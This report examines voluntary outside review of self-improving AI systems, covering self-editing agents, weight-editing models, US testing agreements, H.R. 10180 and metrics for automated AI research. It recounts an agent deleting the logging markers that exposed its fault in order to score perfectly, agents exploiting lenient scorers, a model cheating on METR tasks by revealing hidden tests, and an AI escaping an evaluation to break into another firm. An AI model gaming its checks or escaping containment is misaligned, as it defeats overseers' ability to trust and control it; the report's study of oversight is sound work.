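# Voluntary review of self-improving AI systems before deployment

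## What is a self-improving AI system, and what does it mean to review one before deployment?

A self-improving AI system is one that changes itself, or does research that produces a better successor, so that part of a later version's ability comes from earlier versions. In a review before deployment, someone outside the laboratory examines the system before the laboratory puts it to use. The review is voluntary if the laboratory may decline it without legal penalty.

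The idea of machines improving machines goes back at least to 1964, when the computer scientist I. J. Good wrote that a machine smarter than people would set off an "intelligence explosion". *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, starts from Good's idea. Researchers now use the term "recursive self-improvement" for a loop in which each improvement makes the next one easier or faster. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) collects versions of this idea. In one from 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes an early AI that designs a better version of itself, a process that may continue until it ends in superintelligence.

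Most self-improvement so far is more modest. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) applies the term to systems that revise their own outputs, adapt the software around them, train on data they generate, or carry out AI research. It helps a reviewer to know which part changes from one version to the next, which can be the software around a model, the model itself, or the next model the laboratory builds.

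### Agents that rewrite their own code

A large language model consists of many numbers called weights. Training determines the weights, which normally do not change afterwards. To do work on a computer, the model also needs ordinary software that provides prompts, tools for running commands and editing files, and a procedure for using them. The model and this software together make an agent. A self-modifying agent rewrites the software but does not change the model.

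The theoretical ancestor is Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the rewrite will help. Nobody can supply such proofs for a practical system. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test, and their system works in rounds:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of agents. At the start the archive holds a single simple agent with two tools, one for shell commands and one for editing files. Agents with high scores have better odds, agents with many offspring have worse ones, and nobody's odds fall to zero.
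2. The parent analyses the logs of its own test runs and proposes one feature to add.
3. The parent writes that feature into its own code, which yields a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts ten programming tasks from a benchmark, a fixed set of problems with automatic scoring. If it copes, it attempts 50 more, and on one of the two benchmarks the strongest candidates go on to a total of 200.
5. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive. Otherwise the system discards it. The next round may branch from any agent in the archive, including a mediocre one.

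The branching matters because the best agent's ancestors included two versions that scored worse than their parents, and a system that always built on its latest version did worse.

After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved had risen from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real repair jobs in open-source Python projects, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. These figures are now dated, since the self-editing ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. One run took about two weeks. A comparison with a version in which the original agent wrote every change is still relevant. That version's gains tapered off early, which suggests that the better agents were also better at improving agents. The loop was narrow, though, because people had fixed the model, the benchmark, the archive and the rule for choosing parents, and the agent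 could not change any of them.

In a side experiment, Zhang and colleagues had the system try to fix a fault in which the model claimed to have used a tool when it hadn't. They detected the fault through special markers in the logs. One agent reached a perfect score after two modifications by deleting the code that wrote the markers, against its instructions, and the fault remained. A reviewer who looked only at the score would have picked that agent as the best of the run, but the change to the code showed how it had reached that score.

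Two systems from 2026 extended the design. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made the procedure that proposes changes editable too. What their system learned about improving agents in paper review and robotics carried over to grading mathematics, though they write that the results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement". In *Infinity Machine*, Ganesan (2026) used a locked program, the kernel, to keep a research agent from controlling its own grade. The agent may propose edits to its prompts, tools and memory, and the kernel tests each edit before accepting it. The one self-written edit that reached this test scored slightly better at twice the cost, so the kernel rejected it. Ganesan reports no evidence yet that the system improves itself.

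### Systems that change their own weights

A model can also help change its own weights by writing the material it is trained on. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) had a model write study notes for itself. Given a passage, the model listed implications of the passage, and a standard training algorithm then updated the weights using that list. A further round of training rewarded the model for the notes that had helped most. Accuracy rose from 33.5% to 47.0% on questions the model answered without access to the passages.

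Two papers from November 2026 did away with the training algorithm. In *Recursive Self-Editing*, Zhang and Li (2026) gave a 27-billion-weight model its own right and wrong answers to mathematics problems and tools for inspecting its internal activity on each. The model wrote short programs that altered some of its weights directly. If the best of eight edits beat the current model on 500 hidden problems, that edit became permanent, and the edited model wrote the next set. Four generations produced gains, and the fifth produced none. Accuracy on a separate set of 500 problems rose from 76.30% to 77.75%, a gain small enough that chance could account for a good part of it.

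The other paper, *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026), reports a larger effect. One edit made another 27-billion-weight model 6.6 percentage points more accurate on 490 problems it had not seen. The same experiment went badly for smaller models in the family, and the 9-billion-weight version submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. Every session started from the original weights, so the gains did not build on one another as they would in recursive self-improvement.

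A programmer can at least read a change to code, but a change to weights alters a table of numbers, and reading the table does not reveal what else the model will now do differently. Zhang and Li partly address this problem by storing each accepted edit as a program that a person can inspect and undo. The program shows how the model built the edit, but only testing can show the edit's side effects.

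### Laboratories where AI does the research

In the broadest case, a company's current model writes code, runs experiments and analyses results for the people building the next model, which then does the same for its successor. No single program edits itself. Toner and colleagues apply the term "automated AI R&D" to any use of AI that speeds up work on AI capabilities, from a coding assistant to a process that AI systems run from start to finish.

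Research engineers and research scientists do most of the work of developing AI. The engineers write and debug code, keep experiments running and assemble datasets. The scientists form hypotheses, design experiments, interpret surprising results and decide how to allocate computing power. AI has made the most progress on the engineering work. One company employee told a workshop that he had used internal AI tools to generate about a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have made himself.

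*Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a RAND paper published in October 2026 (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues), finds that AI already automates significant parts of AI research, with several laboratories reporting that AI writes most of their new code. It also finds that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. That second finding reflects what companies have chosen to publish, since the paper notes that laboratories do not systematically report how much of their research AI carries out or how much of their models' improvement comes from AI-generated ideas.

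The workshop's experts disagreed about whether the engineering gains will spread to the scientific side. Some expected each round of automation to speed up the next. Others thought the tasks AI is now taking over are unusually easy to specify and check, in which case rapid progress on them only means reaching the hard tasks sooner. Toner and colleagues doubt that new data will settle the question in advance, because each side can explain away the evidence that favours the other.

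### The parts of a review

Any review needs someone to submit the system, something to hand over, someone to examine it, and a consequence. Self-improvement complicates all four.

It is not always obvious who should submit a system for review. Ganesan is an independent researcher who paid about $180 to use Anthropic's models for the main experiments. Fan and colleagues worked at universities with a model whose weights anyone can download, and the sessions behind their largest gains each took a few hours on a single graphics processor. In both cases, someone other than the company that trained the model built the self-improving system. Voluntary review arranged with the big laboratories would therefore reach automated AI research first, since that happens inside them, and would miss much of the rest. That is probably tolerable while the small systems stay as weak as these.

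What the laboratory hands over depends on the part that changes.

| Kind of system | What changes between versions | What a laboratory could hand over |
|---|---|---|
| Self-modifying agent | Prompts, tools and code around a fixed model | The code, the archive of earlier versions with their scores, the run logs, and the test that decided which changes stayed |
| System that edits its own weights | The model's weights | The weights before and after, the program or training data behind each edit, and results on problems the system never saw |
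| Automated AI research | The next model and the methods for building it | Access to the model that staff use, internal figures on the share of research it does, and records of which experiments it designed |

Pre-deployment evaluation, the usual form of outside testing, concentrates on the finished model. Testers give it questions and tasks and record what it can do and how it behaves. This covers only part of the table, because testers cannot tell from a finished model how much of it an earlier model designed. Reviewers need the laboratory's own records to find that out.

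The examiner may be a government body, a non-profit or a hired auditor. Each of these systems already contains a kind of examiner, the automatic test that determines which changes are kept. Agents in the Infinity Machine exploited lenient scoring rules four times, usually within one round. The defence that worked was a set of tests that no agent could see, along with deliberate attempts to fool the scorer before relying on it. In two of the four cases, the agent had described the exploit in its own notes before Ganesan found it in the scores. An outside examiner would likewise want tests that the laboratory has not seen, and the logs as well as the results.

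A review also produces a verdict. The Infinity Machine's kernel can reject a change, and it holds back any change with a suspiciously large gain until a person has looked at it. An outside reviewer could in principle recommend a delay, extra safeguards, limits on what the system may access, or no use at all. Under a voluntary arrangement, the laboratory does not have to follow these recommendations unless it has bound itself to do so beforehand. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, contrast AI with nuclear plants, where American regulators keep inspectors on site, and with medicines, whose makers must submit trial plans and results before and during testing.

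### What counts as deployment

Most products are deployed when customers get access to them. AI companies also deploy models internally, for use by their own staff, often well before any public release. Kwon and Casper define internal deployment as making a system available for use exclusively within the organisation that developed it. They distinguish this from development because an internally deployed system is already operating and doing useful work. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) predicts that the most advanced systems will always be used first inside the companies that develop them.

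The internal version may also be riskier. Companies often train the public version to refuse harmful requests and put filters around it, while staff may work with a "helpful-only" version that complies with any request. An internal system may have permission to read the company's private code, change experimental code and start training runs, none of which a customer's chatbot can do. Sarma and colleagues treat this as a separate security problem, because someone who compromised an internal research agent could subtly influence the AI systems it helps build.

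The law does not settle which date counts as deployment. As Kwon and Casper read the texts in January 2026, the European Union's AI Act covers systems that a company puts into service for its own use, but exempts those that it develops and uses solely for scientific research and development. A model that does AI research is a borderline case. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act mention internal use but leave key terms such as "extensively" undefined. A federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would allow enforcement only once a company releases a system to outside users. *AI Behind Closed Doors*, however, finds that in most cases "deploy" can be read more broadly than public release.

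The drafters of a voluntary agreement face the same choice, which determines what the review of a self-improving system can still affect. If the review takes place just before public release, the model may already have spent months writing code and running experiments for its successor. The review can still protect customers, but it can't affect that work. A review before first internal use is early enough to do so, though the system may keep changing the next day. A laboratory could also schedule the review between these two dates, when it first lets a model start training runs or alter the code that trains its successor. The Darwin Gödel Machine went through 80 rounds of self-modification, but its developers never released the agents into real software work, so a rule requiring review only before release would never have applied.

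## What voluntary review exists, and what has been proposed for self-improving systems?

An American AI laboratory that wants an outside review can send its models to a government testing centre, offer them to the security agencies, or invite independent evaluators in. None of these arrangements is specifically for self-improving systems. The government's tests focus on whether a model could help someone break into computers or build weapons. In August 2026 two members of Congress introduced a bill that would add questions about self-improvement to the government's testing agreements, but laboratories could still refuse to sign them.

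### Testing agreements with governments

The oldest arrangement dates from 2024, when Anthropic and OpenAI each signed a memorandum of understanding giving the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), access to their models for testing. In *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, NIST called the agreements the first of their kind. The institute became CAISI in 2025 and CAISSI in autumn 2026.

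Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements with CAISI in May 2026. The government had by then renegotiated its older agreements to fit the Trump administration's AI policy. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* outlines how the testing works. A company gives CAISI a model before its public release, often with safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can see what the model can do, including tasks it would normally refuse. Experts from other agencies may take part, and some testing can take place in classified settings. CAISI can also assess a model after its release. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models.

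The agreements therefore allow CAISI to test a model that only a company's own staff have used, which is useful for reviewing automated AI research. But the company chooses what to send, and NIST's announcement mentions no duty to submit a model it keeps for internal research.

The announcement does not mention self-improvement either. *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to US government AI testing programme* (Desmarais, 2026) lists the subjects of the tests as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. In 2024, the American and British institutes jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on software and AI development, among other subjects, and some of the tasks required the model to make another machine-learning model better or faster. So government testers can examine this ability when they and the company agree to it. But the public accounts of the agreements contain no commitment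 to do so every time, and no right to see records of how much of a model an earlier model built.

The agreements also have no basis in statute and give the government no power to block a release, The Next Web reported in 2026. An amendment to another House bill, H.R. 9363, would provide part of that statutory basis. The House Science Committee's text would require NIST's director to set up a process for companies to enter voluntary agreements for classified or unclassified evaluations. That would make the programme harder for a later administration to drop, but companies could still decline to take part.

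Britain's counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), also tests frontier models under voluntary agreements. An American company can have the same model tested in both countries, as Anthropic did in 2024, but neither government can require the company to wait for the results before release.

### The June 2026 order and its unpublished framework

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which created a second route to government review. The order put the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, in charge of it. NIST, the home of CAISSI, has only a consulting role. Section 3 gave the agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework with the following steps:

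1. A developer asks the government whether a model under development is a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides, using a classified benchmark of the model's "advanced cyber capabilities".
2. If the model is covered, the developer may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

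In the second step, the review lasts up to 30 days before a model's release to the trusted partners, which may happen well before the public gets the model. News reports have often shortened this to "up to 30 days before release", so the government could see a model earlier than they suggest. But 30 days is a maximum, and a developer that offered three days would still be within the order's terms. The same section rules out reading the order as creating a compulsory licence or permit for new models.

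The order covers only models that are skilled at hacking, so it would exclude a model that was excellent at designing AI experiments but mediocre at breaking into computers. The two abilities may often occur together, since both depend heavily on programming, so the order could cover some self-improving systems by accident. The government would still be testing those systems for hacking rather than for their ability to improve AI. The order's most useful feature for reviewing self-improving systems is probably the phrase "under development", because it lets a laboratory approach the government before a model is finished.

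The agencies completed the framework by the deadline at the start of August. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes its tests as cybersecurity assessments of what frontier models could do in an attack. Little else is public. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), and the threshold at which a model becomes "covered" is classified. Many policymakers had expected to read the framework because the order did not classify the framework itself, but the White House decided to give the details only to participating companies, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported a day later. It was also unclear whether any foreign government could become a trusted partner.

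The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). CBS News found no requirement for anyone to release the results or name the companies that take part. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that his company submitted its GPT-6 Astra model. The public knows of this review because OpenAI chose to mention it. Secrecy about the hacking tests is easy to justify, since a published benchmark could help attackers or let developers train for the test. That argument is weaker for the framework's ordinary terms, such as how long a review lasts and what a company must do about a bad result. The agencies weren't asked in the order to add anything about AI research, and outsiders can't tell whether they did.

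Some observers also doubt that the framework is voluntary in practice. Hess (2026) raised the question in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* before the agencies had finished the framework. By December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) had described a proposed licensing law as, in effect, a formal version of what the administration already does. If these observers are right, companies face more pressure to submit than the order's text implies, but the review would still be of hacking skills.

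### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" here means AI in general. Under the Accord, the companies check themselves and hire someone to review those checks, while the government does no testing.

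Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of oversight. First, the company sets up controls to monitor its models' capabilities and behavior during both training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks and unauthorized access to computer systems by the models. An internal team then checks that the controls work. An external auditor or evaluator assesses them independently, and a committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any faults.

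The Accord set no dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that at a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December 2026. They are to have minimum standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027, and they "will aim" to have the board committee meet by then.

Each company has wide freedom in how it does this. There is no common auditor or prescribed testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, and companies need not publish the audits. They also face no penalty for failure, according to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House's Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached*. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), saw the Accord as a move in the opposite direction from the June order, towards what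 Trump called "self-policing".

The promise might still be enforceable through the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that deceive the public. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* argues that the commission could use this power against a laboratory that breaks a public commitment. The argument is plausible, and the case would be easy against a company that hired no auditor at all. But the promise is worded so that a company could keep it by hiring a lenient auditor, which will make other cases difficult.

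For self-improving systems, the Accord's main attraction is that its controls apply during training, before there is a finished model to review. The control on access is also relevant to internal research systems. However, the published accounts do not list automated AI research among the risks that companies must monitor. The auditor assesses the controls, and could truthfully report that they all work without asking how much of the next model's design came from an AI system.

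Several of the same companies made a looser promise in November, when ten AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere, joined six governments in the Paris call for AI safety and security. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that the companies agreed to permit some independent testing of their models, give early warnings and shut systems down when things go wrong. Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments have not signed. It is not clear how anyone would enforce the commitments.

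### Evaluators inside the laboratory

An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works temporarily inside an AI company, with access close to that of its own researchers. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for such evaluators in a September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He committed Anthropic to having them whether or not its competitors did the same. Altman promised that OpenAI would match the commitment.

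In November OpenAI named its first four evaluators. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each will do:

- Apollo Research will examine selected models, including some that OpenAI has not released, for signs that they could covertly work against their developers' intentions. It will also assess whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice, using training data and records of past interventions.
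- METR, a non-profit that measures how well AI systems carry out long tasks, will make two assessments, one of alignment and one of monitoring. Both concentrate on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour.
- Transluce will look for gaps in the tests of alignment that OpenAI runs after training.
- Goodfire will analyse models while they are still in training. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but it will publish findings too.

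Depending on the assessment, evaluators may see source code, saved versions of a model from different points in training, the data used to train and test it, and the systems that monitor it. They can also talk to the people who did the work. This goes well beyond the access described for the government's tests, and it includes much of what a reviewer of automated AI research would need. An evaluator who can compare saved versions and read the code that produced them has a reasonable chance of finding where an AI system made the decisions.

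The four projects examine whether models behave as intended and whether OpenAI would catch them if they didn't. None of them is meant to measure how much of OpenAI's research its models carry out, or how much faster the research goes as a result. METR has experience with such measurements, so the gap comes more from how OpenAI and its evaluators defined the work than from a lack of expertise. OpenAI calls this a first phase, and a later one could include them.

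OpenAI expects the evaluators to produce reports, some of them public, and presents the programme partly as a way of meeting its obligations under the Accord. ITPro does not mention any power for an evaluator to stop a training run. An embedded evaluator can raise an alarm much earlier than a government tester, but OpenAI decides whether to act on it.

### The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, clause by clause

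The *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* (2026), H.R. 10180 in the US House of Representatives, is the closest proposal to voluntary review of self-improving systems. George Whitesides, a Democrat from California, and Pat Harrigan, a Republican from North Carolina, introduced it in August. In *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, Whitesides' office presents the bill as a response to a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the government for tools to pace automated AI development. The office also argues that the federal government has no reliable way to know how fast AI is taking over the work of AI research.

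The bill is short and would amend the law that defines NIST's work on AI. Its first provision would have NIST's director assess trends in what AI systems can do, including their ability to carry out AI research autonomously. The director would draw on whatever laboratories disclose under the rest of the bill, and on other information. Whitesides' office describes this as "directing" the government to monitor the trends, while the bill's official title uses the more cautious word "authorize" for the assessments. The bill sets no deadline for an assessment and does not require NIST to publish one or send it to Congress.

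Under the next clause, the bill's main device, NIST's director "may not enter into" a memorandum of understanding for the pre-deployment evaluation of a frontier AI system unless the memorandum and the evaluation meet two requirements. The director decides which systems count as frontier systems. Because the prohibition applies to the government, the bill can make demands of laboratories while leaving them free to refuse, though the government does not get the evaluation if a laboratory declines to sign.

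The clause restricts only new agreements, so those that the five laboratories have already signed would apparently continue unchanged until somebody renegotiated them. It also binds only NIST, so the NSA and the other agencies that run the June framework could keep reviewing models without asking about self-improvement.

Under the first requirement, the memorandum must oblige the developer to disclose, when the director asks, information about how far an AI system was used to build the model under evaluation. The bill gives three examples:

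- a metric on this that the developer already keeps in the ordinary course of business;
- an estimate of how much of the AI system's work took place without human review;
- a description of the method behind that estimate.

PolicyRisk's *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act*, an online summary, describes these items as required. The Act's text is looser, since the duty arises only "upon request" and the list opens with "such as any of". A director could ask for all three, for something else, or for nothing. The first example is also easy for laboratories to provide because it covers only figures they already have, and many keep some, such as the share of new code that AI writes. A laboratory without such a metric would not have to create one, although the director could still ask it for an estimate.

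OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. OpenAI wrote that its researchers had used Codex, its coding system, to monitor and debug the model's training run, and that early versions of the model had helped to improve its training. Outsiders can learn from this that the model contributed to its own development, but not what share of the work it did. Under the bill's requirement, NIST could ask for that share, how OpenAI had calculated it, and what part of the work nobody had reviewed.

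The estimate of unreviewed work is the most informative of the three, but also the hardest to interpret, because the bill does not define "human review". If one AI system writes fifty changes to the training code, a second checks them, and an engineer reads a summary and approves the batch, one laboratory could count all fifty as reviewed and another could count none. The description of the method would let NIST see which rule each laboratory had used, but the laboratories could still use different rules, so NIST might struggle to compare their figures or combine them into a trend.

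The disclosure also covers only the AI systems that helped to build the model under evaluation, not what that model is now doing for its successor. The second requirement partly makes up for this by requiring every evaluation under a new memorandum to test the model's own ability to conduct or assist AI research autonomously. Whitesides' office says this would "standardize" such evaluations, but the bill prescribes no test, passing score or common method.

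The bill requires no action if the answer is alarming. It sets no threshold, gives NIST no power to delay a model, and attaches no penalty to a false or incomplete disclosure. *Congressman Pat Harrigan Co-Leads Bipartisan Bill to Track Self-Improving AI* (2026), from Harrigan's office, presents it as a merit that the bill creates no new mandates and keeps participation voluntary. This design could discourage laboratories from signing, because they would have more to disclose and gain nothing in return.

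The bill would also have done little about the event its sponsors cite. Whitesides' office points to an AI system that escaped from an internal evaluation in July and broke into another organisation's computers, with no federal agency knowing about it in advance. The description matches the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. H.R. 10180 applies to models that a laboratory has submitted for pre-deployment evaluation, and it does not define deployment. It does not require laboratories to tell the government about internal tests or accidents during them. Under the bill, NIST might have known beforehand that the laboratory's models were becoming more capable of autonomous research, but it would not have known about the test.

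OurCongress' *H.R. 10180* (2026) shows that the bill was introduced on 27 August and referred to the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology. In early September it had one cosponsor, Harrigan, and had received no votes. These trackers show no later action. If the bill doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

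### Proposals beyond the testing agreements

Other proposals address AI development inside the laboratory. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, a 2025 paper by researchers from several countries, recommends four safeguards for companies whose AI agents do a significant part of the development work. Developers should understand the safety-critical details of how they train and test their systems, even once AI has automated those steps. They should be able to detect agents that misuse computing power, for example by starting an unauthorised training run. They should protect their most important software against theft by people or AI agents. They should also quickly tell their home government about any potentially catastrophic risk from automated research.

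Only the last of these involves an outsider. Unlike a testing agreement, it calls for disclosure when a new danger appears, which may be months before any release or in a system that the company never means to release. That suits self-improving systems better than a schedule based on product releases. The weakness is that the company decides whether a danger is serious enough to report, and it may be slow to recognise one that its own models helped to create.

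In *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, published in Hyperdimensional in February 2026, the policy writer Dean Ball observes that the United States relies mostly on faith in the laboratories. It has no testing requirements for AI systems engineered by other AI systems, and no specific legal limits on what a laboratory may do with the results. He nevertheless opposes imposing such standards by law for now, because he doubts that policymakers could design them well.

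Ball's reason is uncertainty about how much automated research will speed things up. In his most cautious scenario, noticeably better models arrive every one or two months instead of every three or four. In his most dramatic one, superintelligence follows within a couple of years. A rule written for either scenario would probably fit the other badly. This is a stronger argument against detailed standards than against gathering information, which is useful in both scenarios and is most of what H.R. 10180 is meant to do. But even the cautious scenario is awkward for existing forms of review, because a 30-day examination would take up at least half of the time between models.

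*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, tries to find measures that would be worth taking whichever scenario comes true. It puts transparency first, recommending that both the government and the public know more about automated AI research. The government would then specify thresholds at which such research is likely to pose severe risks. If a company's research passed one, the government would give it incentives to move resources away from the riskiest work and towards making further automation safer. H.R. 10180 lacks such a consequence, although Fist and colleagues are unsure whether slowing research in this way would do more good than harm.

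One of their tests for a good policy is that it should not systematically disadvantage more cautious laboratories. H.R. 10180 does poorly on this test because only laboratories that volunteer for evaluation would have to reveal how they use AI in research. The burden is small as long as they only have to hand over an existing metric, but it would grow if NIST asked for more.

Congress also has stronger measures before it. Hashim and colleagues describe the SAFE AI Act, a draft from late 2026 that would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before both internal and external deployment. In *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* (2026), the Center for American Progress calls for a special committee of both chambers to take up automated AI research. The SAFE AI Act would be compulsory rather than voluntary, but it names internal deployment as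 a point for review, which neither H.R. 10180 nor the June order does.

| Scheme | Who submits what, and to whom | When | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI agreements (in use) | Five laboratories give CAISSI models, often with safeguards reduced | Before release, sometimes after | Feedback to the company; no power to block |
| June 2026 order (framework finished, terms unpublished) | Any willing developer gives federal agencies a model with strong hacking skills | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get it | Early access for the partners; no licensing power |
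| White House Accord (first steps due by January 2027) | Six companies show their controls to an auditor they choose | During training and deployment | Board committee sees to repairs; no penalty |
| OpenAI's outside evaluators (first phase) | OpenAI gives four organisations models, code, data and access to staff | During and after training | Reports, some of them public; OpenAI decides what to do |
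| H.R. 10180 (in committee) | Developers that sign with NIST disclose AI's share of the work on request, and NIST tests the model's research ability | During pre-deployment evaluation | None for a worrying result |
| *Bare Minimum Mitigations* (proposal) | Developers report catastrophic risks from automated research to their home government | When the risk emerges | Left to the government |
| Institute for Progress plan (proposal) | Companies give the government and the public more information on automated research | Continuously, with thresholds | Incentives to shift resources to safer work |

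The two most promising pieces in the table are H.R. 10180's question about how much of the work AI did and OpenAI's use of evaluators. The bill's question comes late, and the bill provides no independent way to check the answer. OpenAI's evaluators start early and can examine the evidence, but nobody has asked them to assess how much of the work AI did. A laboratory could combine the two now, without any new law, by adding AI's share of the research to its evaluators' assignments and letting them publish their findings.

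Even that would leave the individual changes unexamined. None of the schemes in the table has an outsider test each edit to a laboratory's system, as the kernel does in Ganesan's Infinity Machine, and these systems work too fast for any outsider to do it by hand.

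## How can self-improvement be measured?

The most direct way to measure self-improvement is to run a project twice, once with the AI system's help and once without it. The Darwin Gödel Machine paper could make this comparison because one run took only about two weeks. A laboratory can't repeat its past year of research without AI, so a reviewer of automated AI research has to rely on indirect measures, all of which are incomplete.

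*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes fourteen such figures. The table sorts them by the question they help answer.

| Question | What a laboratory would measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Could the model do AI research? | Scores on research tasks; experiments comparing people, AI systems and mixed teams | Test tasks are tidier than real research |
| How much of the research does AI do? | How researchers spend their time; AI's part in major decisions; number of researchers; uses of computing power; computing's share of research spending; what AI may do without approval | Most of these also change for ordinary business reasons |
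| Is progress getting faster? | Computing power needed to reach a fixed score; staff estimates of their own speed-up | Efficiency gains have many causes, and staff estimates are subjective |
| Are people still in control? | Faults in AI-written work; attempts by AI systems to sabotage research; tests of whether monitors would notice sabotage; tests for misaligned behaviour | Faults and sabotage that nobody detects are missing from the count |

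### Scores on research tasks

An outside tester can most easily measure how well a model does on set tasks that resemble an AI researcher's work. MLE-bench uses machine-learning competitions, PaperBench tests whether a model can replicate published papers from scratch, and RE-Bench compares AI agents with human experts on research engineering. These tests require only access to the model, so a government centre could run them under its existing agreements.

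Anthropic repeats one test of this kind for every model it releases. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and must make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Anthropic warns against treating the 52-fold figure as a real-world training speed-up, because it depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. Comparing models on the same code is more informative.

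In that test, people had fixed the goal in advance and a program could check the result. Researchers also have to decide what is worth trying, which is harder to test. Anthropic collected 129 moments from real research sessions in which the researcher had taken a detour, showed its models the work up to that point and asked each what it would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. It preferred the suggestions of the best model of November 2025 51% of the time, and those of Mythos Preview 64% of the time. But on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The rise to 64% therefore shows that Claude is getting better at spotting mistakes, but not that it has better judgement than the researchers.

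Tests also become less useful as models improve. In 2024, models reproduced about 20% of the results in CORE-Bench, a test of rerunning published research. Fifteen months later, they reached its ceiling. Once several models score close to 100%, a reviewer can't use the test to tell which is the best researcher. Chan and colleagues add that test problems can leak into training data and that scores depend on the software around the model.

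### The time horizon

METR's time horizon addresses the ceiling problem by measuring the length of the tasks a model can complete. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. As eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out, this differs from how long the model can keep running. A ten-hour task counts as ten hours even if the model finishes it in ten minutes.

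Claude Opus 3 had a time horizon of about four minutes in March 2024, and two years later Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about twelve hours. Anthropic estimates that the horizon has recently doubled roughly every four months, which poses a problem for any review with a fixed timetable.

The measure is weakest for long tasks, which are now the ones that matter. When METR (2026) updated its set of tasks in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more and estimated the rest. The trend also depended somewhat on the mix of tasks.

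A larger problem appeared in June, when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same software. In one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the secret tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
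|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Outside the range METR considers reliable |

The interval in the middle row is so wide because discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks. Its upper end, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

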